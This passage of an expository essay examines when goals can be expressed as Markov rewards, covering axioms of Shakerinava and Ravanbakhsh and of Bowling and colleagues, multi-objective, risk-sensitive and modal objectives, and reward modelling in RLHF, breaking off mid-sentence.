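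The multiplier allows preferences that a plain sum does not. Suppose a walker reaches an inn by a scenic path, worth 2, or a dull road, worth 1. At the inn she orders soup, worth 5, or stew, worth 4. The path gives her a cold, however, and she then enjoys her meal only a tenth as much. She prefers soup to stew whichever way she came, so her preferences are memoryless. The path and soup are worth 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 together, while the road and stew are worth 1 + 4 = 5. Taken separately, she prefers the path to the road and soup to stew, yet she prefers the road with stew to the path with soup. In a plain sum, two improvements can't make the total worse. (If the state recorded the cold, a plain sum could represent her preferences by giving smaller rewards for meals eaten with one.)

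Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum. Roughly, earlier history must not affect how much better one continuation is than another, even when both are only part of a larger lottery. The walker violates this because the gap between soup and stew is 1 after the road and 0.1 after the path.

Additivity makes every multiplier equal to 1. An even chance of a history h or nothing is as good as the same lottery written in the other order, an even chance of nothing or h. Under additivity, the two remain equally good when we put a step t in front of the first branch of each. An even chance of "t, then h" or nothing is then exactly as good as an even chance of t alone or h alone. In utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 unless u(h) is zero. Ordinary discounting, with m(t) = γ at every step, is therefore memoryless but not additive. Shakerinava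 and Ravanbakhsh leave out the discount and point out that a chance of the run ending at each step can simulate it.

An agent may care only about where a history starts and ends. Its utility is then the difference φ(s′) − φ(s) between the values of the final and initial states. Chess fits this form, since only the result counts, but gymnastics doesn't, because the judges score the whole performance.

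Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that none of these axioms matter if a goal is a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, because rewarding the agent for matching the policy's actions makes that policy optimal, as in Shah's construction. Whether the reward hypothesis is true therefore depends on what we mean by a goal.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a behaviour. If the goal already specifies what to do, it leaves little for the computation that McCarthy called intelligence. They define goals without mentioning an environment, so that the agent still has to work out how to achieve them. To turn Sutton's sentence into a statement that they can prove or refute, they make four assumptions:

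1. A goal is a preference over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions.
2. One policy is at least as good as another if, at every length beyond some point, the histories it produces form a lottery that is at least as good.
3. Rewards rank policies by their expected total in the same way, at every length beyond some point. Both the reward and the discount may depend on the current observation and action, and the discount lies between 0 and 1.
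4. The hypothesis holds if, for every goal, there is a reward and discount that rank all policies exactly as the goal does.

The four vNM axioms are enough to guarantee a history-dependent reward, which is the change in utility at each step. To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

The case γ = 1 is the easiest to follow. Suppose a woman has an even chance of a holiday or an ordinary week, and must choose in advance which of the two would start a day late. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between the two resulting lotteries, however much she prefers the holiday. Either way, she has the same chance of a holiday and the same chance of a day's wait.

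An impatient woman would rather delay the ordinary week. Suppose the holiday is worth 10, the ordinary week 0 and the wait itself 0, and a day's delay multiplies the value of what follows by γ = 0.9. Delaying the holiday gives an expected utility of ½ × 9 = 4.5, and delaying the ordinary week gives ½ × 10 = 5. Making the delayed outcome slightly more likely restores the tie. In the general axiom its probability is 1/(1 + γ), which is about 52.6% here, and both lotteries are then worth about 4.74.

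In general, for any step t and any lotteries A and B over histories, the agent must be indifferent between

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

In terms of utilities, this means that putting t in front multiplies the difference between A and B by γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has a utility of the form

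u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The vNM theorem gives a utility function u, which we can shift so that the empty history has utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history consisting of t alone. Applying the fifth axiom with A = h and B = the empty history gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)[u(h) − 0], which rearranges to the formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, so any two continuations satisfy the axiom. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the usual return except that the discounts can vary.

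The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that recovers r and γ from preferences known to satisfy the axioms. It compares single steps and the same steps taken twice, using break-even odds to put them on one scale. For example, if one press has a utility of 2 and two presses have 3.8, then 3.8 = 2 + γ × 2, so γ for a press is 0.9. (If a single press were worth 0, this comparison would reveal nothing about γ and we would need another.)

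The task of pressing exactly once violates the fifth axiom. Let A be a press and B a wait, so that u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. Adding a press before each turns A into two presses, worth 0, and B into a press and a wait, worth 1. The difference in utility between the first and the second changes from 1 to −1, so γ would have to be −1.

The never-press task passes, even though no bounded reward with a fixed discount below 1 can rank all policies correctly for it. A wait gets r = 0 and γ = 1, and a press gets r = −1 and γ = 0. The zero discount removes everything after the first press, so every history with a press has a utility of −1 and every history without one has a utility of 0. In the earlier choice between two motors, with a 50% chance of a press at step 1 or a 60% chance at step 100, the expected totals are −0.5 and −0.6. The arm therefore correctly chooses the first motor, whatever the delay.

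Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom if γ is 1 at every step, and to their memorylessness axiom if γ can be any non-negative number. The second equivalence needs an exception for γ = 0. For example, an arm whose goal is never to press becomes indifferent about everything after its first press, so its preferences aren't memoryless.

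### The two counterexamples revisited

Bowling and colleagues trace Abel's two counterexamples to different causes. The counterexample with policies that differ only at a station the arm never reaches violates their second assumption. These policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so no goal in this sense can favour one over the other.

The XOR task violates the fifth axiom. Let A be pressing at blue and B be waiting there. A is better than B if the arm has just waited at red, and B is better than A if it has just pressed at red. Because γ cannot be negative, adding an earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between A and B but cannot reverse it. The first case therefore requires u(A) > u(B), and the second requires u(B) > u(A). Later work by Abel and others resolved the counterexample by adding information to the state. For example, if the state records the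 arm's last action, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite is Markov and expresses the preference for alternating.

So far, the observations have been the agent's own. Bowling and colleagues also consider objective goals, where the preferences belong to a designer who may see more than the agent does. If her preferences over her own histories satisfy the five axioms, a reward that depends only on her current observation can express them. She multiplies each reward by the discounts so far and sends the result to the agent, which maximises the undiscounted sum of the numbers it receives.

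Her observations may also include a record of the past. If she keeps the three-valued tally of presses, a reward for pressing exactly once is Markov from her point of view, though the task may still be hard for the arm to learn if it can't observe the tally.

If a run has a known length and the designer keeps a complete record of it, she can set the reward at each step equal to the change in utility. Every preference that satisfies the vNM axioms can then be expressed by a reward that depends only on her current record. The fifth axiom therefore restricts goals only after we have decided what counts as a single observation.

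### How much the theorem settles

Under the assumptions of Bowling and colleagues, the reward hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that satisfy the five axioms. This completely answers one precise version of the question, but they don't present it as confirming or refuting Sutton's original sentence. They also don't claim that everybody's goals satisfy the axioms. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate them, and Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. This seems fair, but it doesn't show that people's goals are any more consistent than their choices.

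The fifth axiom is also necessary only if the reward has to be right for every possible history. Suppose the button locks after one press, the arm can see whether it is locked, and only presses of an unlocked button count. The preference for pressing exactly once still violates the axiom, because it ranks histories in which the arm presses an unlocked button twice. But these histories never occur here, and an undiscounted reward of 1 for pressing an unlocked button ranks all policies correctly. Abel's linear program is therefore the better test for a single known environment. The five axioms describe goals that a designer can write once as a Markov reward and use in any environment.

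The rule for comparing policies is also a choice. Bowling and colleagues call it one simple way to handle runs that never end, and mention Pitis's treatment as an alternative. Abel, who co-authored the 2021 and 2023 papers, later wrote with Ho that the link between preferences over histories and preferences over policies is one choice among many. Abel and Ho leave open which other axioms for goals might be reasonable, and whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or preferences.

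## Multiple objectives, risk and possibility, 2022 to 2026

The five axioms determine which goals a Markov reward can express, but it is often hard to tell whether a practical objective satisfies them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) started from three kinds of objective that designers might want: trading off several goals, avoiding risk, and keeping options open. They found that Markov rewards can express almost none of the objectives in each class. Some of these objectives are still utility functions over histories and break only the fifth axiom, so a Markov reward can express them if the state records more of the history. Others break independence or continuity, so no utility function over histories can express them, whatever the state records.

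### Several objectives and one reward

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to Ann and Ben. Reward function R₁ gives 1 for each parcel Ann receives, R₂ gives 1 for each parcel Ben receives, and both have the same discount. Every policy has two expected returns, J₁ for Ann and J₂ for Ben, and the designer needs a rule that ranks policies by these two numbers. Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount, ranks policies the same way as the rule. They prove that if any Markov reward gives the same ranking, some weighted sum w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ does too. The same holds for any number of objectives.

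The reason resembles Harsanyi's argument that social welfare is a weighted sum. The rule depends only on J₁ and J₂, so it ranks two policies with the same J₁ and J₂ equally, and the single reward must give them the same return. Every expected return is a linear function of the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Since the single reward's expected return is linear in those counts and is the same whenever J₁ and J₂ are, it must be a weighted sum of J₁ and J₂, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. An MDP can have infinitely many histories, and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries. Their theorem also has no Pareto condition, so the weights can be zero or negative.

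By the theorem, a reward function generally can't express the goal of putting the worst-off person first. Suppose the robot has one parcel. It can give the parcel to Ann, with expected returns of (1, 0), give it to Ben, with (0, 1), or toss a coin, with (½, ½). A designer who ranks policies by the smaller of J₁ and J₂ prefers the toss, which scores ½ while the other two score 0. Under a weighted sum, the toss is worth the average of w₁ and w₂, so it can't beat both of the other options. A utility function over histories can't express the designer's ranking either, because the ranking violates independence, as did the doctor's preference for tossing a coin to decide who got the kidney. The exception is when one person's expected return is at or below the other's under every policy, because that person's return alone then decides the ranking.

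The theorem also rules out strict priorities. Suppose the robot's first objective is to avoid accidents, and it compares deliveries only between policies with exactly the same accident risk. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It satisfies independence but breaks continuity, like the earlier example of refusing any risk of death for chocolate, so no utility function over histories can express it. A weighted sum instead trades accident risk against deliveries at a fixed rate. If an accident subtracts 1,000 and a delivery adds 1, the robot will accept an extra accident risk of 1 in 2,000 for one more delivery.

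In a single known environment, a large enough penalty for accidents can still make the right policy optimal. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between their accident risks, and a large enough penalty makes even that difference outweigh any gain in deliveries. But randomised policies can have arbitrarily close accident risks, so no penalty is large enough to rank all of them correctly.

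### Objectives with different discounts

If the objectives have different discounts, even fixed weights fail. Suppose Ann's parcels have a discount of 0.9 per step and Ben's 0.5, and the designer gives the two returns equal weight at the start. After three steps, Ann's objective has a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729 and Ben's 0.5³ = 0.125, so hers counts almost six times as much.

The right action therefore depends on how much time has passed. Suppose at each step the robot can bring Ann a parcel worth 1 to her or Ben a parcel worth 2 to him. Ben's parcel is worth more at the first step (2 against 1) and the second (1 against 0.9), but Ann's is worth more at the third (0.81 against 0.5) and every later step. The best plan is to serve Ben twice and then always serve Ann. If the state is the same at every step, no Markov reward makes this plan better than all others.

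The designer's objective is the sum of two returns, so it is a utility function over histories and satisfies the vNM axioms. It breaks only the fifth axiom, which allows a single multiplier for each step. Delaying a parcel by one step multiplies its value by 0.9 if it is Ann's and by 0.5 if it is Ben's. Letting the discount vary from step to step doesn't help, because the same step would still need two discounts.

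Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis and co-authors with a 2022 proof that some problems with several objectives can't be reduced to problems with one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title. Under its approach, the robot would keep a running factor for each person, multiply Ann's by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.5 after every step, and add up the rewards weighted by these factors. If the robot instead reset the weights to be equal at each step, it would keep planning to serve Ben twice and then Ann. It would carry out only the first step of each plan before replanning, so Ann would never get a parcel.

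### Scoring each run or scoring the average

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of applying a utility function to returns. A designer can score each run and average the scores, which suits tasks where the result of every run matters, or she can average the returns over all possible runs and score the averages. The two methods agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, but not for most other functions. Suppose the robot has one parcel and the score is the smaller of the two people's returns. If the designer scores each run first, tossing a coin for the parcel is no better than giving it to Ann, because someone always goes without and every run scores 0. If she averages the returns first, the coin toss scores ½.

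Fairness, limits and caution each come in both versions:

| | Score each run, then average | Average over runs, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | the average of the smaller number of parcels | the smaller of the two average numbers |
| A limit on damage | a fixed cost for every run with more than one breakage | no more than one breakage on average |
| Caution | the average square root of the return | the average return minus a penalty for its variance |

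The objectives in the middle column assign a number to each history and average those numbers, so they are utility functions over histories and can violate only the fifth axiom. The objectives in the right-hand column violate independence.

Skalse and Abate define their rules on averages, but their intuition for the worst-off rule fits the middle column, though this doesn't affect their theorem. They suggest that the best choice between the two rewards may depend on how much of each the agent has already received, so that no policy based only on the current state is optimal. That is true if each run must be fair. If only the averages count, tossing a coin at every step gives Ann and Ben half the parcels each, and no policy with a memory can do better.

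Vamplew and colleagues also see a practical advantage in keeping the utility function separate from the reward. They imagine a mining company that has promised its customers a set amount and would suffer reputational damage of unknown value, h, if it fell short. Suppose each unit sells for 1, the contract is for 100 units, and the penalty for a shortfall is 20. Normal operations produce 110 units, while a risky excavation produces 200 or 50 with equal chances. The risky plan is worth 125 − ½(20 + h) = 115 − h/2 on average, which beats 110 only if h is below 10. If the reward is the amount mined, the company can train policies for many values of h together and let its managers choose among them afterwards.

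### Limits on an average

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected sum of one reward, subject to limits on the expected sums of others. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to argue that such an objective violates both independence and continuity. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice, so there are four possible histories. It should maximise the expected total of r₁ while keeping the expected total of r₂ at zero or above, and any lottery that meets this limit ranks above any that doesn't. As printed, however, their independence argument works only if the history RR meets the limit, while their continuity argument works only if RR violates it. Both arguments work if each L adds 5 to r₁ and subtracts ½ from r₂, each R adds ½ to r₂, and LL replaces RR in the continuity argument.

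| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| LR | 5 | 0 |
| RL | 5 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

These preferences violate independence, because mixing two options with the same third option can reverse their ranking. An even chance of RL or RR has an average r₂ of 0.5, so it meets the limit and ranks above LL, which doesn't. If each option is then mixed half and half with RR, the mixture containing RL averages 1.25 on r₁ and 0.75 on r₂, while the mixture containing LL averages 5 on r₁ and exactly 0 on r₂. The mixture containing LL now meets the limit too, because the spare r₂ from RR makes up for the shortfall in LL, and it ranks higher because it has more r₁.

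LR ranks above RR, which ranks above LL, so continuity requires some gamble between LR and LL to be just as good as RR. But LR exactly meets the limit on r₂, so any chance of LL violates the limit and makes the gamble worse than RR. With no chance of LL, the gamble is LR, which is better than RR.

Constrained objectives also have unusual best policies. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out that these policies may have to randomise and may depend on the probabilities of the starting states. If the agent above chooses only once, R earns nothing, L violates the limit, and a coin toss between them earns 2.5 on average and just meets the limit. If half of all runs instead start in a safe place where the agent receives an r₂ of ½ whatever it does, it can choose L in all the remaining runs, because the average of r₂ is still 0.

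A weighted sum r₁ + λr₂ can't reproduce this. With λ = 5, L and R are both worth 2.5, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is always choosing L. With any other λ, the toss isn't optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that a constrained objective reduces to a Markov reward only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

### Caution about the return

Many designers would prefer a policy that reliably earns a return of 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists usually model this caution by applying a concave function, which rises more and more slowly, to the outcome. With the square root, the safe policy scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the risky one ½√11 ≈ 1.66. The square root of the return assigns one number to each history, so a utility function over histories can express this caution.

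A Markov reward can't express this objective, because the agent's choice depends on how much reward it has already collected. Suppose the same agent already has 100. The safe option now scores √105 ≈ 10.247, and the gamble scores ½(√100 + √111) ≈ 10.268, so the agent gambles. The earlier reward has reversed its preference, which violates the fifth axiom.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if two Markov rewards have the same discount of at least 0.5 and their returns rank every conceivable history in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A rising concave function of the return also keeps histories in the same order, so it cannot be the return of a Markov reward unless it is a straight line. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists commonly use.

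Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the discount to be at least 0.5, but it does need some lower bound. Suppose γ = 0.1 and three actions earn 0, 1 and 2. The first step at which two histories differ then decides which has the higher return, because all later rewards, discounted to that step, add up to less than a quarter of a point. Raising the middle reward from 1 to 1.2 doesn't change the order of any two histories, but the new return isn't a rescaled version of the old one. This hardly matters in practice because designers typically use discounts of 0.9 or more.

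The assumption of a fixed discount matters more. Let the utility of an undiscounted return G be 1 − e^(−αG), where a larger α means more caution. If the agent earns r and then G, its utility is

1 − e^(−α(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) (1 − e^(−αG)).

This has the form of a reward, 1 − e^(−αr), plus the utility of the remaining rewards multiplied by a discount, e^(−αr). With α = 0.1 and r = 2, the new reward is about 0.18 and the discount about 0.82. If no reward is negative, the discount never exceeds 1 and all five axioms of Bowling and colleagues hold. An agent with this utility needs no memory because its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much it has already earned.

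The theorem also covers histories that may be impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate mention a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, so a Markov reward can reproduce any function of the return. They consider this exception unhelpful because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. The tree is an extreme case of state augmentation, since each state identifies the whole path to it.

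### A penalty for variance

Some designers instead subtract a penalty for variance and rank policies by

E[G] − λ Var(G),

where E[G] is the expected return, Var(G) is its variance, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Suppose the two random rewards are equally likely and λ = 3:

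| Choice at the second step | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| the same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here, as for any λ above 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward. If the state doesn't record the first reward, no policy based on the state alone can do this, so no Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and point out that recording more in the state fixes the problem.

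Recording the first reward allows a Markov reward for the best policy, but it doesn't recover the full ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With λ = 3, a sure total of 2 scores 2 and a sure total of 1 scores 1, so the agent prefers 2. Mixing each half and half with a total of 0 reverses the preference. An even chance of 2 or 0 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2. An even chance of 1 or 0 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25. No expected utility can produce this reversal, however much of the past the state includes.

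This is a serious fault in a measure of caution. After a lucky first reward of 1, the agent in the table turns down another 1 to keep the totals of its good runs closer to those of its bad ones. An agent that maximised the expected square root of its return would always take the extra 1. The variance penalty also gives the agent a reason to abandon its plan, because no randomness remains after it receives the first 1, and taking the second 1 then gives a higher score when the same measure is recalculated. Unless a designer wants totals close to a target, a concave utility seems the better choice.

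### Adding the stock to the state

A concave utility of the return depends on the past only through the rewards collected so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds one number, called the stock, to the state. The designer chooses its starting value c₀. After a reward r, the stock changes from c to (c + r)/γ.

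Suppose the designer wants a return of 6 with γ = 0.9, and so sets the initial stock c₀ to −6. If the first reward is 2, the stock becomes (−6 + 2)/0.9 ≈ −4.44. The agent then needs a return of about 4.44 from the next step onwards, since 2 + 0.9 × 4.44 ≈ 6. After t steps, the stock plus the remaining return equals (c₀ + G)/γᵗ, where G is the return of the whole run. The agent can therefore judge the whole run from its present state and stock, without remembering individual rewards.

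Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards and stores an expected return for each state. The method of Ávila Pires and colleagues works similarly, but stores the whole probability distribution of returns for each combination of state and stock. It can keep the return close to a target or maximise conditional value at risk, a common risk measure that averages the return over the worst cases, for example the worst 5%.

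The method works only for objectives that meet two conditions. First, if one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain so when the starting point is random. All expected utilities of the return satisfy this, but the variance penalty doesn't, as the lotteries over 2, 1 and 0 showed. Second, multiplying every return by γ must preserve the ranking of any two distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary, and that together they are sufficient for runs of limited length. For endless discounted runs, they also assume that the score changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the distribution. They don't know whether this third condition is necessary. The square root meets the first two conditions but fails the third because it is infinitely steep at zero, so their guarantee covers it only for runs of limited length.

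In one of their examples, a run can last forever and the goal is any return above zero. At each step, the agent can wait or take a reward of 1, which ends the run. Waiting one more step and then taking the reward still achieves the goal, so waiting always looks as good as acting. The method can therefore produce a policy that waits forever and never achieves the goal. Demski's agent could put off pushing its button in the same way.

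Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep learning version and tried it on small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, they could make one trained agent aim for different final scores by changing only its starting stock.

### What the agent could have done

Some instructions concern possibilities. For example, "Always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to avoid places it couldn't return from, but not to go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what could or must happen, as opposed to what does happen. The Eiffel Tower is brown, for instance, but it is a modal fact that it could have been another colour.

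A modal reward is a function R◇(s, a, τ) of the state, the action and the environment's transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after every action in every state. One example gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't reach the start. The function needs τ because the agent's path alone doesn't show which other paths it could have taken.

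Two buildings each have a corridor and a storeroom. The storeroom door opens from both sides in the first building but locks behind whoever enters in the second. A robot that enters the storeroom and stays there has the same history of states and actions in both buildings, but it can return to the corridor only in the first. A utility function over such histories must give both runs the same number, so no single function of this kind can express the instruction "keep a way back" for both buildings.

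For any single transition function τ, an ordinary Markov reward can express a modal task, because the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. Skalse and Abate prove that one ordinary reward can do this for all transition functions only if the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward in every environment, even though the modal reward depends on τ.

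Modal tasks fall outside the framework of Bowling and colleagues because it defines goals as preferences over histories, without reference to an environment. They therefore don't have to break any of its five axioms. If the state also records whether the door locks, the penalty for entering the storeroom becomes Markov again, and a robot that doesn't know whether the door locks can plan using its beliefs about it. This works for a known list of possible locks, but in general the state would have to describe the entire transition function.

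Skalse and Abate object that writing a separate reward for each environment is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments the designer doesn't know. They also argue that modal tasks are useful in practice because a simulation may underestimate the risk of an accident. A robot trained to avoid places from which it could quickly get into danger has a margin for such errors, unlike one trained only to avoid the danger itself. Research on preventing AI systems from causing side effects often uses such objectives.

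### Vector rewards with lower bounds

Several researchers have looked for formalisms that are more expressive than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the agent several Markov rewards and a lower bound for each. A policy is acceptable if each of its expected returns meets its bound.

This can express the XOR task of pressing at exactly one of the robot arm's two stations. In Miura's solution, waiting earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, pressing earns 0 on both, and the lower bounds are 2 and −8. The discounted number of waits must therefore lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, this number is 0 for never waiting, 10 for always waiting, and 4.74 or 5.26 for waiting at only one station, so only the two policies that press at exactly one station satisfy the bounds.

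They also accept a policy that tosses a coin at every station, which averages 5 discounted waits. Miura proves that bounds can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same discounted counts of states and actions as some mixture of acceptable ones. Tossing a coin at every station gives the same counts as an even mixture of the two right policies, so any bounds that accept both of those must also accept it. An even mixture of the two wrong policies, always pressing and always waiting, also gives these counts. The bounds therefore accept this mixture but reject each policy in it, which violates independence.

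Suitable bounds always exist if all the listed policies are deterministic and no acceptable one has the same counts as an unacceptable one. Miura's proof uses at most one reward for each unacceptable policy, which is two in the XOR task but could be billions in an environment with 20 states. Fewer may be enough, but Miura gives no algorithm for finding them.

### Rewards in order of priority

Shakerinava and colleagues take the axiomatic approach to strict priorities, starting from a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If we drop continuity and keep the other three vNM axioms, the agent still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically. If we also assume memorylessness, the utility of a history is again a reward for the first step plus a multiplier times the utility of the rest, but the rewards are lists and the multipliers are matrices.

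Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if any chance of one catastrophic outcome is worse than any safe lottery, and the preferences otherwise satisfy continuity. The agent first compares the probabilities of catastrophe and, if they are equal, the expected rewards from runs that stay safe. If a step earns 5 and the plan that follows has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the step adds only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the expected reward, because its reward doesn't count in a run that ends in catastrophe.

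These agents behave more like ordinary reward maximisers than constrained agents do. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy based on the current state is best from every starting state. They conclude that these properties of MDPs don't depend on continuity. However, the proof assumes that the agent discounts every number in the list. The catastrophe model doesn't discount the probability of catastrophe, so the result doesn't directly cover that model over an endless run.

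Strict priority is also very demanding. A delivery robot that put avoiding accidents strictly first would never leave the depot if leaving raised its accident risk by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is allowed, which may be uncommon. One possible use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a restricted test environment.

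### Preferences that change with experience

In the July 2026 paper that derives an agent's memory from its preferences, Haskell keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity but lets the agent's attitude to risk depend on the past and depart from expected utility. The agent must still be dynamically consistent, as Pitis also required. An agent that applies a variance penalty anew at each step is not, because it will want the second reward of 1 after either first reward, but beforehand it prefers a plan that sometimes refuses it.

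Haskell also separates the effect of experience on beliefs from its effect on tastes. After a flood, a farmer might think that floods are more likely, or she might care less about luxuries. Under additional conditions, the agent's memory splits into one part for beliefs and another for tastes. If the available choices depend on the past only through this memory, and some technical conditions hold, planning with the smaller state finds a policy that is optimal even among those that use the complete history.

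### What the richer formalisms cost

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and determined, for each pair, whether either can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Many of the practical options are incomparable, meaning that neither can. For example, reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two can't. Linear temporal logic marks each history only as a success or a failure, so in an environment without randomness it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order.

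Surprisingly, a function of a single Markov return, applied to each run before averaging, can express any objective that a utility function over histories can. This works because rewards can be chosen so that every history has a different return. If a press earns 1, a wait earns 0 and γ = 0.1, then "press, wait, press" returns 1.01, and the digits record the whole history. The function can then assign any value to that history. But such a function may give very different values to almost identical returns, so we can conclude little from this result about what smooth functions, such as the square root, can express.

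Functions of several average returns can express even more, including thresholds on the probability of an outcome. To express everything they can, they may need a separate reward for every possible transition. An environment with 20 states and 3 actions has 20 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 possible transitions.

The formalisms at the top of the comparison, such as an arbitrary ranking of all lotteries over histories, can express everything that those below them can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these top formalisms is tractable to optimise in general, but they haven't proved it, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work. They consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, and some of their results don't carry over to policies with memory.

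Restricted versions of the richer objectives can be much easier to optimise. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the score is a smooth function of several expected returns, an agent could learn by repeatedly adjusting its policy in the direction that raises the score fastest. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already do this for a single return. A smoothed version of the worst-off rule would be a smooth function of this kind.

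## Reward as the central concept in alignment, 2021 to 2026

AI developers now use reward mainly to train language models. Researchers in AI alignment, who want AI systems to do what people intend, use the concept both to specify how a model should behave and to predict what it will pursue after training. Reward could serve the first purpose well even if it serves the second badly.

### One score for a whole response

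In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, the complete response counts as a single action, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Developers usually set the discount factor γ to 1.

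*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the raters' preferences as preferences over trajectories, not single actions, because a response is a sequence of tokens. The reward model is therefore a utility function over short histories. It can give a high score to responses that state a warning exactly once, just as a utility over histories could represent pressing a button exactly once. The language model also chooses each token based on all the earlier text, so the state already contains the whole exchange so far, and the limits on Markov rewards don't constrain the reward within one exchange.

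*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a conversation with several turns, a response's score can depend on what came before, because the prompt can include the earlier dialogue. But if training scores each response separately, it ignores how the response affects later turns. Suppose a guess scores 5 and leads to a second answer that scores 4, while a clarifying question scores 3 and leads to a second answer that scores 9. The question leads to a higher total, 12 against 9, but training on single responses favours the guess. Scoring the complete conversation would fix this.

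Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate at every token how likely the response is to end in a correct answer. They assign values to unfinished responses much as Armstrong's conversion did to unfinished histories, and the reference policy is whatever wrote the training examples. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over a line of algebra, the line could receive a reward of 0.3.

Process reward models label each reasoning step as correct (1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1), given the steps before it. This reward is history-dependent, and its sum may not match the quality of the answer. For example, a solution with nine correct steps and one error that makes the answer wrong totals 8, while a correct three-step solution totals 3.

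The full training objective also includes a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point:

expected score − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under π₀. Suppose two responses have equal scores and π₀ gives each a probability of 50%. Always writing the same response incurs a penalty of λ log 2, or about 0.69λ, while choosing between the two with equal probability incurs none. The objective therefore ranks a coin toss above both sure options, as the doctor with one kidney did, and so violates independence. The reward model is a utility function over responses, but no utility function over responses can express the complete objective.

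According to Halpern and colleagues, the best policy for this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. An extra point of score multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 when λ = 1, and by about 22,000 when λ = 0.1. Small errors in the scores can therefore greatly change the model's behaviour.

### Many raters, one score

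Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability

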